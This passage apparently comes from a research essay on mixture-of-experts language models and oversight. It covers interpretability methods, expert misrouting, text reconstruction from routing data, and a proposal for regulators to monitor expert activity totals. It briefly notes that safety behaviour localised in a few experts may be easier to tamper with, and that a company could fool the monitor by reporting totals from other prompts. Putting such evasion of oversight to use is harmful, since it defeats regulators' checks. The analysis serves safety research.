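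3. Discard experts that are important for many unrelated requests. Bandarkar and colleagues excluded about 5% of all experts this way.
4. Switch off the remaining experts and repeat the requests that failed.

The fourth step matters because the failure may have caused the difference in routing. For example, once a model starts writing an insult, its router will send later tokens to whatever experts handle insults.

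If the failure stops, the investigator has found experts that it depends on, but those experts may be harmless by themselves. Consider a simplified case in which a model behaves badly whenever the contributions of several parts add up to at least 1:

| Contributions | Total | Total with one part off | Result of switching off one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part adds 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | The failure stops |
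| Two parts add 0.6 each | 1.2 | 0.6 | The failure stops, whichever part is off |
| Three parts add 0.6 each | 1.8 | 1.2 | The failure continues |

If a failure involves two parts, each looks responsible although neither could cause it alone, and if it involves three, none looks responsible. A real case might involve parts that are each doing a normal job: an expert for chemical names, another for numbered instructions, and attention heads that fail to pass on a warning from earlier in the conversation.

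A model can also go wrong because its router chooses the wrong experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used correct solutions to reasoning problems to compare the experts a model selected for each token with other sets that needed the same amount of computation. The router usually chose well on tokens where the model was confident. But on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard problems, there were consistently other sets that made the correct next token more likely. This happened in all four models tested. Someone who examined only the experts that ran could miss this problem, because each expert might be working correctly.

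Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which scores only the experts that the router selects, so the router gets no feedback on whether others would have done better. This kind of explanation is useful, but it concerns the training method rather than a faulty part of the model.

### Can anyone explain a complex system from its parts?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by reverse-engineering its internal workings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more of this work and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had given little insight into how models behave, because the field wrongly assumes that a large network can be explained from its parts upward. They think this is impossible for any complex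 system, including a large network, the weather or a brain.

Splitting a network into experts doesn't answer this objection. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight experts in each of its 48 layers for every token, so someone who knew exactly what each expert does would still have to work out how 384 of them interact.

Bandarkar and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They accept that studying neurons has failed to explain large models reliably, and propose experts as a larger and more manageable unit. Using experts helps only if the behaviour of interest is visible at that level. Their own results suggest that a model stores much of its knowledge in several places.

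Simon's work on near-decomposability offers a stronger reply in principle. His building is a complex system too, but the temperature within each room soon evens out, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe it. A complex system can therefore be explained through its parts unless the links between them carry too much detail to ignore. The shared residual stream of a standard mixture-of-experts model could easily carry that much. Researchers could test this by replacing what one group of experts sends to another with a short summary and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

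*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses a related claim, that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do. It recommends judging such claims one at a time instead of dismissing the whole field. That seems right for oversight, where people often need to answer a narrow question. Shilov and colleagues could test whether a model had lost its knowledge of biology without explaining how it had stored that knowledge. The objection is much more serious for an auditor who wants to rule out every dangerous behaviour, because that requires explaining how the parts combine.

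The two sides may also expect different things from an explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to clarify its concepts and refine its methods.

### Who benefits, and who can see the routing?

Developers choose MoEs to save computation, so overseers will often get models with experts whether or not those experts help with oversight. When Li and Wicker wrote in early 2026, every openly available model in the top fifty of LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, was an MoE.

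Developers have less reason to make the experts more modular. EMO scored slightly below a standard MoE on most tests, and a company competing on a leaderboard may not accept even a small drop in scores. Balancing the load over larger batches is more attractive because it improved both a model's predictions and its specialisation by domain in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Safety behaviour may also be easier to tamper with if it is localised in a few known parts.

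Outside overseers also normally lack access to a closed model's routing data, which stays with the company that runs it. The company has a good reason not to share this data freely, because it can reveal the text the model processed. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. On passages of 32 tokens, the network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

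This is possible because the choices contain so much information. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, which is about 15 bits per layer, or at most 363 bits over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the model's actual choices contain no more than 206 bits per token, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 201,000 takes at most 18 bits. They conclude that companies should protect routing data as carefully as the text. The result also suggests that a developer who can already read a conversation won't learn much more about its subject from the routing. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examines the further privacy risk that routing data could show whether a particular text was in a private training set.

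Lv and colleagues propose a compromise between users, the company and a regulator. The company would send the regulator only the total activity of each expert over a whole prompt, without the text or the experts chosen for each token. The regulator would train a detector on labelled test prompts and use it to score these totals. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct artificial medical prompts from the totals and recovered some general information, but none of the exact sensitive details.

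Sharing totals is much better for privacy than sharing every choice, but only a few methods of attack were tested. The proposal also assumes that the company cooperates. A company with something to hide could report totals from different prompts, and the regulator couldn't check them against the text.
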